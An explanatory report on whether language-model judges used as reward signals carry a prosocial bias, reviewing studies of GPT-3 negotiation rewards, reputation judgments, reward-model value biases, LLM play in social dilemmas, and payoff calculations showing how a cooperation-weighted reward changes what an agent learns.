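# Is language-model prosocial bias a safety asset or a distortion in agent rewards?

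## How a language model can reward an agent, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates what it did, and adjusts to get higher rewards in future. For most of the field's history, programmers wrote the rule that produced the reward, such as one point for a won game. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used language models to produce rewards, by giving the model a written account of what the program did and asking it to rate the behaviour. A score that stands in for a hand-written reward in this way is called a proxy reward, and the language model that produces it is called a judge.

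Suppose a used-car seller trains an agent to bargain for them. The seller would accept as little as $8,000 for a car, and a typical buyer would pay up to $10,000, so any price in between leaves both better off. The seller wants as much of that $2,000 as possible, but also wants the agent to stay honest and civil, which is hard to put into a formula. So a language model reads each finished negotiation and judges whether the agent did well. It tends to approve of prices near $9,000 and mark down prices near $9,800, though nobody asked for an even split. After enough training, the agent stops pressing once it reaches $9,000, and the seller loses several hundred dollars a sale without knowing why.

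The judge in this example has a prosocial bias, meaning that it tends to favour cooperation, fairness or other people's gain more than the stated objective calls for. The same verdicts would have been correct if the seller had asked for a fair price. People disagree about whether such a bias is an error in the reward that designers should remove, or a safeguard against agents that harm others in pursuing their instructions.

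### Rewards, policies and games

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out, training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A common family of methods raises the probability of actions followed by high returns and lowers the probability of the rest. This procedure does not take the designer's intentions into account. If the rewards favour even splits, that bias is part of the return G, and training optimises for it too.

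Yang and colleagues distinguish three sources of reward in language-model training. The first is a separate reward model, which developers fit to comparisons that people or other models labelled. The second is a rule that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The third is a language model that judges the output directly. A language model's bias can enter the reward through its direct judgments, or through a reward model trained on its labels.

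Such biases are easier to see in games, because the explicit payoffs show which choices are selfish and which are generous. A central idea in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

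In the stag hunt, the players have to trust each other, but neither is tempted to cheat. Two hunters can together catch a stag worth, say, 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, because neither hunter gains by being the only one to switch.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but people in experiments often refuse offers they find unfair. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so cooperation can't benefit both. The car sale is partly cooperative and partly zero-sum, because a deal benefits both parties but the choice of price within the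 $2,000 range only moves money from one to the other.

### How GPT-3 trained negotiators

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, introduced the idea of prompting a language model to serve as the reward function for another agent. Their judge was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so their figures are outdated, but their design is still the clearest to learn from. They too started from a negotiation, with two styles that are hard to express as a formula. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want a stubborn agent to argue for her salary, they suggested, while a new hire who wants a good relationship with the company may want a more versatile one.

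Before training, the user writes down the objective once, either as a short description or as a few labelled examples. The agent then plays an episode, which is one complete run of the task, and a hand-written program turns the episode into text. In a negotiation, this text lists the offers and the final division. The prompt to GPT-3 combines a description of the task, the user's objective, the text of the episode and a question asking whether the agent's behaviour meets the objective. A second program converts the "Yes" or "No" in GPT-3's reply to 1 or 0, and the learning algorithm uses that number as the reward to update the policy before starting another episode. Because the reward has only two values, GPT-3 cannot mark a deal as slightly too greedy, and any bias it has shows in which episodes get a "Yes".

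The wording of the objective had a large effect on GPT-3's accuracy. In the ultimatum game, Kwon and colleagues trained responders for users with different thresholds. Some users would refuse less than 30% of the money, some less than 60%, and some anything other than exactly half. GPT-3 had to infer the threshold from ten examples, or from one example with an explanation. Averaged over the preferences, its labels were right 91% of the time, compared with 67% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. Without the explanation, its accuracy from a single example fell by an average of about 32%.

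A second set of experiments used four games in which two players each choose between two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. This time GPT-3 saw no examples and had to pick the outcomes that met a named objective: the greatest total payoff, equal payoffs, the best result for whoever gets least (which the researchers called Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls), or Pareto-optimality, meaning that no player could get more without another getting less. Different outcomes often meet these objectives, as in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above.

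| Outcome | Payoffs | Greatest total | Equal payoffs | Best minimum | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One defects | 5 and 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | no | yes | no | no |

GPT-3's average labelling accuracy was 0.61 when the prompt stated the objective and 0.19 when it did not. An answer scored zero if it included any outcome that did not qualify. Agents trained on these labels were more accurate than the labels, at 0.88 with an objective and 0.54 without, because an agent needs to find only one qualifying outcome. Their task was also easier than a real player's, because each agent chose both sides' actions at once and did not have to predict an opponent's.

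The 0.54 does not show that GPT-3 leaned towards fair or cooperative outcomes when it was given no objective. Kwon and colleagues scored those answers only against total payoff, equality, fairness to the worst-off and Pareto-optimality, with no category for answers that favoured one player's own gain. Evidence of a cooperative default would have to come from tests that also record selfish answers. They calculated that random answers would have a labelling accuracy between about 0.08 and 0.17, depending on the objective, and they describe GPT-3 without an objective as behaving much like a random guesser that often invented payoffs. An agent can also reach about 0.54 by chance. In their version of Chicken, another of the games, the outcomes are 2–2, 1–3, 3–1 and 0–0, and an agent that picked among them at random would satisfy the objective 9 times in 16, or 0.56, on average across the four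 objectives.

The negotiation experiment gives more evidence about what a judge will reward. An agent named Alice and a partner named Bob had to divide some books, hats and balls. Each valued the items differently and did not know the other's values. Each could earn at most 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers gave GPT-3 three example negotiations, each with a yes or no label and a short explanation, but no definition of the style it was to reward. They defined "competitive" as Alice getting more points than Bob and "push-over" as Alice getting fewer. Agents that GPT-3 rewarded for being competitive finished 2.92 points ahead of Bob on average and reached agreement in 88% of negotiations. Push-over agents finished 2.95 points behind and always reached agreement.

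So a language model can reward competition when the user asks for it. In this small game, three examples were enough to override any inclination GPT-3 may have had towards generous bargaining. The numbers call for some caution because they measure Alice's lead over Bob, while a user normally cares about their own total. An agent could increase its lead by lowering its own total, as long as Bob's fell further. The user also got nothing from the 12% of competitive negotiations that broke down.

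Kwon and colleagues then asked ten people to choose a style for their own agent. Four chose accommodating styles such as "polite" or "compromising", four chose tougher ones such as "stubborn" or "ambitious", and two chose "versatile". On a five-point scale for how well an agent matched the chosen style, they rated the agent trained for that style 3.72 on average and one trained for the opposite style 1.56. Ten people cannot represent users in general, but their choices suggest that a judge with a fixed bias toward either accommodating or tougher styles would serve some users badly.

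### Judges in current training

Current systems keep the basic design and usually split the verdict into several criteria. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge answers true or false to each criterion on a list, called a rubric, and each true answer earns that criterion's weight. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 have reported rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines, though often with only partial documentation. Shan and Shao also warn that a rubric can make its writers' cultural or institutional biases look like an objective standard.

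Language-model judges are most attractive where no simple rule can set the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, gives this reason for using them and lists their robustness under prolonged training as an open problem. Developers do check judges against people. For *ParaAgent* (2026), a system that trains agents to use software tools, the researchers compared the judge with human labels on 100 examples and found agreement of 89% on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. Agreement rates don't measure the direction of the errors. Random errors make training noisier, but errors that all favour generous behaviour teach the agent to be generous.

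Some researchers use judges to score social behaviour itself. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read complete conversations, including negotiations, and rate how much each remark contributed. On each criterion, a remark's reward is the score of the whole conversation multiplied by the remark's share of the credit. They combined the scores for reaching the speaker's goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, trained a reward model on the result, and used that model to train the agent. The reward therefore gives explicit weight to the relationship with the other party, which Yu and colleagues justify as a means to the speaker's own goal. The trained agents did reach their goals more often than earlier systems. Good relations can help an agent reach its goal, so a judge that rewards them is biased only if it gives them more weight than the objective warrants.

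That weight may depend on which model does the judging. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) reports training on negotiation dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller 2024 model, as the judge. When the researchers had the newer GPT-5.2 score 100 of the dialogues twice, its score matched the training judge's in only 27 or 28 of them, though it came within one point in more than 80. It also used a lower range of scores. The two judges would therefore have given an agent somewhat different rewards for the same conversations.

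Designers don't need a judge when the payoff is easy to compute. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models as sellers and rewarded each one according to the final contract's value to the seller. They chose not to score individual turns because that would require a judge or a rule about concessions, which in their words "bakes in the strategy prior the policy should learn". Their largest model gained 0.078 from this training, on a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a larger effect, with a mid-sized negotiator trained on computed economic rewards earning more than double what much larger general-purpose models earned.

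A computed reward still reflects its designers' choices. Tabacof and Joglekar set the penalty for no deal so that even the worst contract earned the seller more than walking away. They built in this strong push towards agreement themselves, but unlike one that comes from a language model, it is visible to anyone who reads the formula.

### What "prosocial" can mean

Three different tendencies are called prosocial, and a judge may have one without the others. One of the negotiations that Kwon and colleagues printed shows the difference between the first two. Alice and Bob had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. The hat was worth 7 points to each of them. Only Alice valued the balls, at 1 point each, and only Bob valued the book, at 3 points.

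A judge with concern for others' payoffs counts the partner's gain as good in itself. If x is the agent's payoff and y the partner's, its score rises with something like x + αy, where α is greater than 0. Such a judge would always score a deal higher when Alice gets the balls and Bob the book, because each item then goes to the only person who values it. With α equal to 1, the score would be the same whoever got the hat, since the payoffs total 13 whether Alice wins 10 to 3 or loses 3 to 10, but Alice's user would clearly prefer that she win.

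A judge averse to inequality lowers an outcome's score in proportion to the gap between the payoffs, as in x − β|x − y|. If Alice has the hat, she can change the result from 10–3 to 7–3 by giving Bob the three balls, which are worthless to him. She loses 3 points and Bob gains none, yet a judge with β above 1 scores the second result higher. The ultimatum responder who refuses anything but an exact half is an extreme case, since a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a judge that rewarded only equal payoffs would score mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation.

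Approval of acts labelled cooperative depends on the description, which may have no connection with the payoffs. A judge with this tendency might score an offer higher because the transcript calls it a compromise, or an action higher because its name is "cooperate". If someone swapped the names of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, this judge would reward defection. Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the names of the games and calling the moves "action1" and "action2". Even so, GPT-3 became less accurate on most objectives when they rearranged which payoffs went with which actions, perhaps because its training data contained the games in their usual form. That result doesn't test the effect of the word "cooperate", but it shows that presentation can affect a verdict while the available payoffs stay the same.

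Labels also leave much to interpretation. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) points out that "agents should cooperate" could mean that they should share resources, avoid interfering with each other or actively help each other, and that different models may turn the same instruction into quite different rewards.

### The two positions

On one view, prosocial bias in a judge is a safety asset. Language models learn from human writing, which contains norms of fairness and consideration that nobody has managed to write down as a reward function. A judge that applies those norms passes some of them on to agents, which will later deal with people and other agents whose interests the stated objective leaves out. Su and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that objectives in natural language are aligned with human intent "by default", and they suggest investigating whether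 an instruction to work together smoothly might produce cooperation without any explicit reward for it. Their argument is about stating objectives in language. The safety view goes further, since it would keep the bias towards cooperation even when the objective does not mention it.

The other view is that the bias is a distortion. A reward should measure how well the agent did what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wanted done. If the principal wanted a hard bargain and the judge gives it a lower score, the principal loses out and may never find out. The loss may be greater when the other side is less considerate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, and could then exploit even advanced models. People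 who hold this view need not object to fairness, because they can ask the principal to write it into the objective, where the principal can see what it would sacrifice for fairness and decide whether to accept that.

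## Whether language models favour cooperation when they judge and when they play

Both positions assume that language-model judges favour cooperation without being asked to. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested this on 21 models in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They described short scenes in which one person helps another or refuses to, and asked each model whether its opinion of that person was now good or bad. The prompts stated no objective, and a model could approve of refusals and disapprove of help. A selfish leaning would therefore have shown up as clearly as a generous one, unlike in the GPT-3 experiments by Kwon and colleagues.

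Each scene has a donor, who decides whether to help, and a recipient, whom the model previously thought good or bad. Some versions mention only that the recipient wants help. Others specify, for instance, that the recipient needs money to eat and that the gift would do them more good than it costs the donor. Pires and colleagues combined five wordings with 16 names and several such contexts to produce 43,200 prompts. The results describe an older generation of models, most of which came out in 2024 or before and the newest in early 2025.

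### Verdicts on people who help or refuse

Researchers who study reputation call a rule for reaching such verdicts a social norm. Under all four norms in the table, helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. The norms differ on how to judge someone who helps, or refuses to help, a person with a bad reputation.

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Simulated cooperation, public reputations |
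|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | about 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | about 0.75 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | about 0.24 |
| Stern judging | bad | good | about 0.96 |

All 21 models usually approved of helping a good person. All except Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that approved of almost everything, usually disapproved of refusing to help one. Fifteen models also approved of helping a bad person more than 95% of the time. The models differed on refusing to help a bad person, with Phi-3.5 Mini approving of 3% of these refusals, Mistral Large of 36% and Gemini 2.0 Flash of 73%. Most models therefore fall somewhere between image scoring and simple standing, and in most families the newer and larger versions are closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

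A judge that counted only the donor's own payoff would approve of every refusal and disapprove of every act of help, because helping lowers that payoff and, within a single scene, brings nothing back. No model came near that pattern. The prompts set no objective, so nobody can call the models' verdicts wrong, but the verdicts do show which way a judge leans when the designer leaves the objective out.

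Some of the percentages are less certain than one would expect from the number of prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, especially when the donor had refused to help, and Pires and colleagues left those replies out of the averages. The models were also almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person when the scene spelled out a concrete need and the costs on each side than when it was vague. Changing the people's names, and so their apparent gender or region, shifted approval by up to nearly 10%.

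Pires and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people adopted the models' opinions. 100 players repeatedly meet in pairs, and one player in each pair, the donor, can give up some of their earnings so that the other gains five times as much. Some players always help, some never do, and some help only people with a good reputation. The rest of the population watches and updates the donor's reputation according to the norm. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The last column of the table shows the share of meetings in which the donor helped, when everyone shares the same opinion of each person.

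The differences come from how each norm treats players who withhold help from defectors. Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation and loses help from others. Simple standing removes that penalty, but it also lets players who help everyone keep their good reputation, so defectors can survive on their help. Stern judging prevents this by giving a bad reputation to those who help defectors. Shunning gives a bad reputation to anyone who meets a player with a bad reputation, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread through the population.

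The ranking changes when players form their opinions privately. Suppose one player helps someone they consider good, but an observer considers the recipient bad. Under stern judging, the observer then thinks badly of the helper. Others may disagree about the helper, and cooperation collapses. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts produced the most cooperation of any model's when reputations were public, and almost none when they were private. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so these disagreements do not affect it, and cooperation under it stayed at a moderate level.

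The simulation is about people who take advice from a model, but a designer can also use the verdicts as rewards. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, as in Kwon and colleagues' design, a judge's approval rate is the agent's average reward. These are the approval rates for dealing with a bad recipient.

| Judge | Reward for helping | Reward for refusing | Difference |
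|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.96 | 0.14 | +0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.31 | +0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.69 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.83 | −0.56 |

Training responds to the difference between the rewards for helping and for refusing. On the published rates, 19 of the 21 models would reward an agent more for helping a bad recipient than for refusing, and the two exceptions are the last two in the table. An agent trained on the judgements of any of the 19 would tend to keep helping partners who give nothing back. It would be exploitable, meaning that an opponent who knows or learns how it behaves could inflict losses on it. Training on Llama 3.3 70B's judgements would instead encourage conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with those who cooperate. However, the prompts mention only that the recipient seemed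 bad on an earlier occasion, and a model given a full record of one partner cheating the other might judge the cheater more harshly.

Prompting models to maximise cooperation can make this worse. Pires and colleagues told four of the models that this was the goal and that their opinions could affect people's future choices to help. All four moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad person rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing one fell from 70% to 44%, so a model that had slightly favoured refusal would now reward unconditional help. The models seem to have applied the goal to each act separately, approving of any that was cooperative. In the simulation with public reputations, the norm under which some cooperative acts earn disapproval produced nearly twice as much cooperation as image scoring.

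### What reward models prefer

Developers usually build a reward model by fitting an existing language model to labelled comparisons. That language model has already been pretrained to predict vast amounts of text, and often instruction-tuned to follow requests. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the starting model's values carries over to the reward model.

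Researchers gave ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each prompt, they recorded the score of every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists had classified under agency, which covers individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), or communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

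Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher than Llama-based ones did, and agency words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based ones.

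Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models, before anyone had turned them into reward models. One of their methods uses a result from the theory of preference training. If training maximises a reward but also penalises drifting from the starting model, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Running this backwards, any two models define a reward that would turn one into the other, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities they give to each answer. With p for Gemma's probability of a token and q for Llama's, the researchers scored each token by

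½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would use from dominating the comparison. Llama favours high-scoring tokens and Gemma favours low-scoring ones. In a comparison of one small model from each family, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families. The small models showed the agency and communion split after pretraining alone.

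Training on human preferences reduces the difference but does not reliably remove it. When Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models on the same 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset removed most of it, but the same amount was not enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed markedly, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

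These single-word rankings show that two reward models can have different biases even if they learned from the same data, but they don't show how either would score a negotiation. The question about the greatest thing ever has no wrong answer, so a high score for "love" is not an error. A model judging a game has to assess what the players did and what they earned, and it may not score an even split higher just because it scores the word "compromise" highly. Llama-based models ranked words about fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care and loyalty higher, so a designer who wanted to avoid prosocial bias couldn't tell from these rankings which family to choose.

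### How models play social dilemmas

How language models play games is less direct evidence of how they judge, although developers use the same models in both roles. The evidence from games also looks contradictory, because small open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, cooperate almost constantly in some experiments, while most newer models defect when they play the prisoner's dilemma only once.

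Some of the evidence that language models favour cooperation when they play comes from *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), which had five small open models play 100 rounds and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed between rounds. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions. Gemma 7B cooperated in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Falcon 7B also stayed above 87%. Phi Mini was an exception, cooperating only 28% of the time with a fixed partner, less than people did, and 50% with changing partners.

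This comparison is weak evidence of a cooperative tendency. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each condition only once, and they report no statistical tests. They called the actions "Blue" and "Yellow" to hide the nature of the game. But "Blue" always meant cooperation and always came first in the prompt, so a model that just picked the first option would have looked perfectly cooperative.

Newer models behave differently. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Eight of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, defected essentially every time. The ninth, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, switched between cooperating and defecting. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, and some of the eight are smaller versions of their developers' models, such as GPT 5.4 mini and Claude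 Haiku 4.5. Still, a strong general preference for the other player's gain should have produced some cooperation, and the newer models almost never cooperated.

In repeated games, the newer models vary far more in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares these rates with an average of about 37% for people in prisoner's dilemmas, but that figure comes from one-shot games, in which a partner cannot return a favour later. The 56.1% cooperation rate for people with fixed partners is a closer comparison, though those games lasted ten times as long and the partners were human.

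Affonso reports that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Anthropic's four larger models have similar cooperation rates, between 69.0% and 71.5%. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so for these two companies, knowing the developer is little help in predicting how a particular model will play. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A designer who measures one version of a model can't assume that the next will behave the same way.

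The models also differed mainly in games of cooperation and trust. In auctions and other openly competitive games, the 25 models behaved much alike and stayed near the theoretical benchmarks. In bargaining games between models, they demanded between 32% and 51% of the total being divided, and these demands were unrelated to how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. On this evidence, the car seller has no reason to expect a model with a low cooperation rate to drive, or reward, a harder bargain.

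### Why the two pictures differ

Small open models cooperate a lot and newer models often defect, and much of this contrast seems to come from how researchers set up the game. Size alone does not explain it, because GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini are small for their generation and had two of the lowest cooperation rates in Affonso's data.

Models cooperate much more when a game is repeated. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated essentially never in Kundu and colleagues' single round but 56.8% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from essentially never to about 40%. A selfish player also has reason to cooperate more in a repeated game, because its partner can reward cooperation and punish defection. All the players knew that the games would last ten rounds, so the last round can separate selfish cooperation from a preference for cooperating, because the partner can no longer respond.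 Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine but in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

The behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 is the best sign in these experiments that a recent model values cooperation beyond its strategic use, though Affonso notes that the model may simply not think ahead to the end of the game. The estimate is also rough, because the larger models played each game only once against each opponent, and the opponents were programs with fixed strategies. Even this model cooperated only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, compared with 92.8% after its opponent cooperated. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

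Whether a model reasons before it answers can matter as much as repetition. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models from 2024 play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen models cooperated in every round when they had to answer in one word. When the prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, and the Qwen models defected more, though not consistently. Gao and Raffo required single-letter answers, so their models could not reason before answering.

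Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the cooperation in one-word answers as a failure to play the Nash equilibrium. They had told the models to maximise their own total payoff and that mutual defection was the equilibrium. But two copies of a model earn more by both cooperating than by both defecting, so the models did well at the objective they were given. The models also stopped cooperating when their partner was Llama-3-8B, a smaller model that nearly always defected. Their behaviour against copies is compatible with either a prosocial bias or ordinary reciprocity.

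When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", cooperation in the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with the same neutral names, their rates ranged from 0% to 39%. A model that gave weight to the other player's payoff would have had the same reason to cooperate under either set of names, so much of the apparent generosity was a response to the word "Cooperate". Llama-3-8B changed in the opposite direction. It cooperated 2% of the time in the standard game and 72% in the renamed one, as if it had learned to defect in the famous game without learning the reason for defecting.

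Cooperation that depends on the other player can still be selfish. Kundu and colleagues gave the models a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similarly they and their opponent made decisions. Six of the eight newer models began to cooperate as the score rose, and always cooperated by the time it reached 60% to 80%. Their written reasoning shows that they were still pursuing their own payoff, with little concern for the players' total. If the other player will probably make the same choice, cooperating makes mutual cooperation more likely, which gives each player a higher payoff than mutual defection. Counting cooperative moves can't distinguish this self-interest from concern for others.

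### Where the cooperative tendency comes from

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined what happens inside Llama-3-8B as it chooses. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the list after a given layer, which shows what the model would choose if processing stopped there. The researchers used prompts in which both players had defected in every previous round.

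The readout favoured defection for the first 24 of the 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 near the end and fell to 0.39 at the final layer. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late rise but ended at 0.82. The final probability does not fully predict the model's behaviour, since Llama-3-70B almost always defects when it can reason first. The late rise disappeared when the actions had neutral names.

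A pattern in the readout might be a by-product of the decision, so the researchers tested whether they could change the decision by intervening on the model. They identified a direction, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the model's internal numbers, that separated cooperative from uncooperative cases. Adding this direction at three layers raised the probability of cooperation to 0.97, and subtracting it lowered the probability to less than 0.01, although large amounts made the text incoherent. In a more precise test, they set how much of the direction was present at just one layer, at the last position of the prompt. As they increased the amount in steps, the probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0.00 to 0.93, and the text stayed fluent.

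This is good evidence that the direction causally influences Llama-3-8B's choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect". It is less clear how to find such a direction in another model. When the researchers repeated their procedure on new prompts, they got a direction almost unrelated to the original, and fixing its strength hardly changed the choice. They did not try these interventions on the larger models.

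Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B with its base model, which had only been pretrained, to find out when the tendency to cooperate arises. In the base model, the probability of cooperation climbed to about 0.99 and the final layer did not lower it. So in this model, pretraining produced the tendency and instruction tuning reduced it. They suggest that the tendency comes from the cooperative tone of human writing, but offer this only as an interpretation. The comparison covers one small model and uses an earlier version of their method, with less carefully controlled prompts.

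Christian and colleagues, using other models and methods, also trace a bias to pretraining. Affonso instead attributes the differences in cooperation to the training that each developer adds afterwards, but his data can't settle this because developers also differ in their pretraining. Both accounts could be true if pretraining supplies a cooperative tendency and later training determines how much of it shows in the model's answers. Instruction tuning doesn't always make a model more accommodating, however, and it made Llama-3-8B less so.

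### The gap between judging and playing

Two models with published results in both roles judged very differently from how they played. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved of helping a good person every time and of helping a bad person 97% of the time, but it cooperated only 8.3% of the time when it played. Llama 3.3 70B approved of 27% of those who helped a bad person and 83% of those who refused. Yet as a player it cooperated more often after its opponent had defected (22.2%) than after its opponent had cooperated (14.3%).

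Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts would reward an agent for helping nearly everyone, even though its own play might lead a designer to expect it to reward ruthlessness. People show a similar gap between judging and playing when they praise generosity that they don't practise, and models learn from what people write. But the two tests also differed in wording. Pires and colleagues described people's actions with the words "help" and "not help", while Affonso asked the model to choose between two letters with point values. Since the word "Cooperate" alone can greatly change how a model plays, some of the gap may come from the wording. Separating the effect of role from that of wording would require giving the same model the same game in both roles.

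More importantly, neither Kwon and colleagues nor any of these six papers reports training an agent in a competitive game on rewards from a judge with no stated objective and measuring how much of its own payoff the agent gave up. The claim that prosocial bias distorts what agents learn therefore rests on indirect evidence. Judges approve of help by default, and training favours whatever earns more reward, but how much payoff an agent would lose is unknown.

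Researchers could run a direct test fairly easily by training three copies of an agent in a zero-sum or bargaining game. The first would learn from its computed payoff, the second from a judge told to reward that payoff, and the third from the same judge given only the rules of the game. If the second agent scored lower than the first, the gap would measure the judge's errors when it knows the objective. Any further drop in the third agent's score would measure the effect of leaving the objective out. Repeating the training with neutral names for the actions would show how much of that further drop came from the words in the transcript.

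## What a cooperative reward does to the game an agent learns

Suppose a biased judge's score equals the agent's own payoff plus a term for cooperation. An agent that learns from this score is in effect playing a game with the same moves as the real one but different payoffs. The thresholds below show part of what the agent could lose as a result. They are based on those payoffs for a single round, assuming training finds the policy with the highest expected reward. They are calculations, not experimental findings, except where a sentence names a source.

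### Concern for the other player's payoff

The reward for this bias is again the agent's payoff x plus a weighted share of the other player's payoff y, or x + ay. With a at 0 the reward is selfish. With a at 1 it is a summed reward, meaning that each agent receives the total payoff of all agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent's rewards become:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
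|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + a |

Against a defector, cooperating earns more than defecting once 5a exceeds 1 + a, which happens when a is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it earns more only once 3 + 3a exceeds 5, when a is above 2/3. As the bias grows, the agent therefore starts cooperating with defectors before it starts cooperating with cooperators. At a = 1/2, it earns 2.5 for cooperating with a defector and 1.5 for defecting, so defectors can exploit it. It also earns 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 4.5 for cooperating, so it still takes advantage of anyone who cooperates with it.

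This happens because an agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and the other player gains 4, while an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the other player gains 3. Each point the agent gives up therefore helps a defector more than a cooperator. If the opponent is selfish and always defects, the agent's real payoff falls from 1 to 0 as it learns to cooperate, but its reward rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so a designer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

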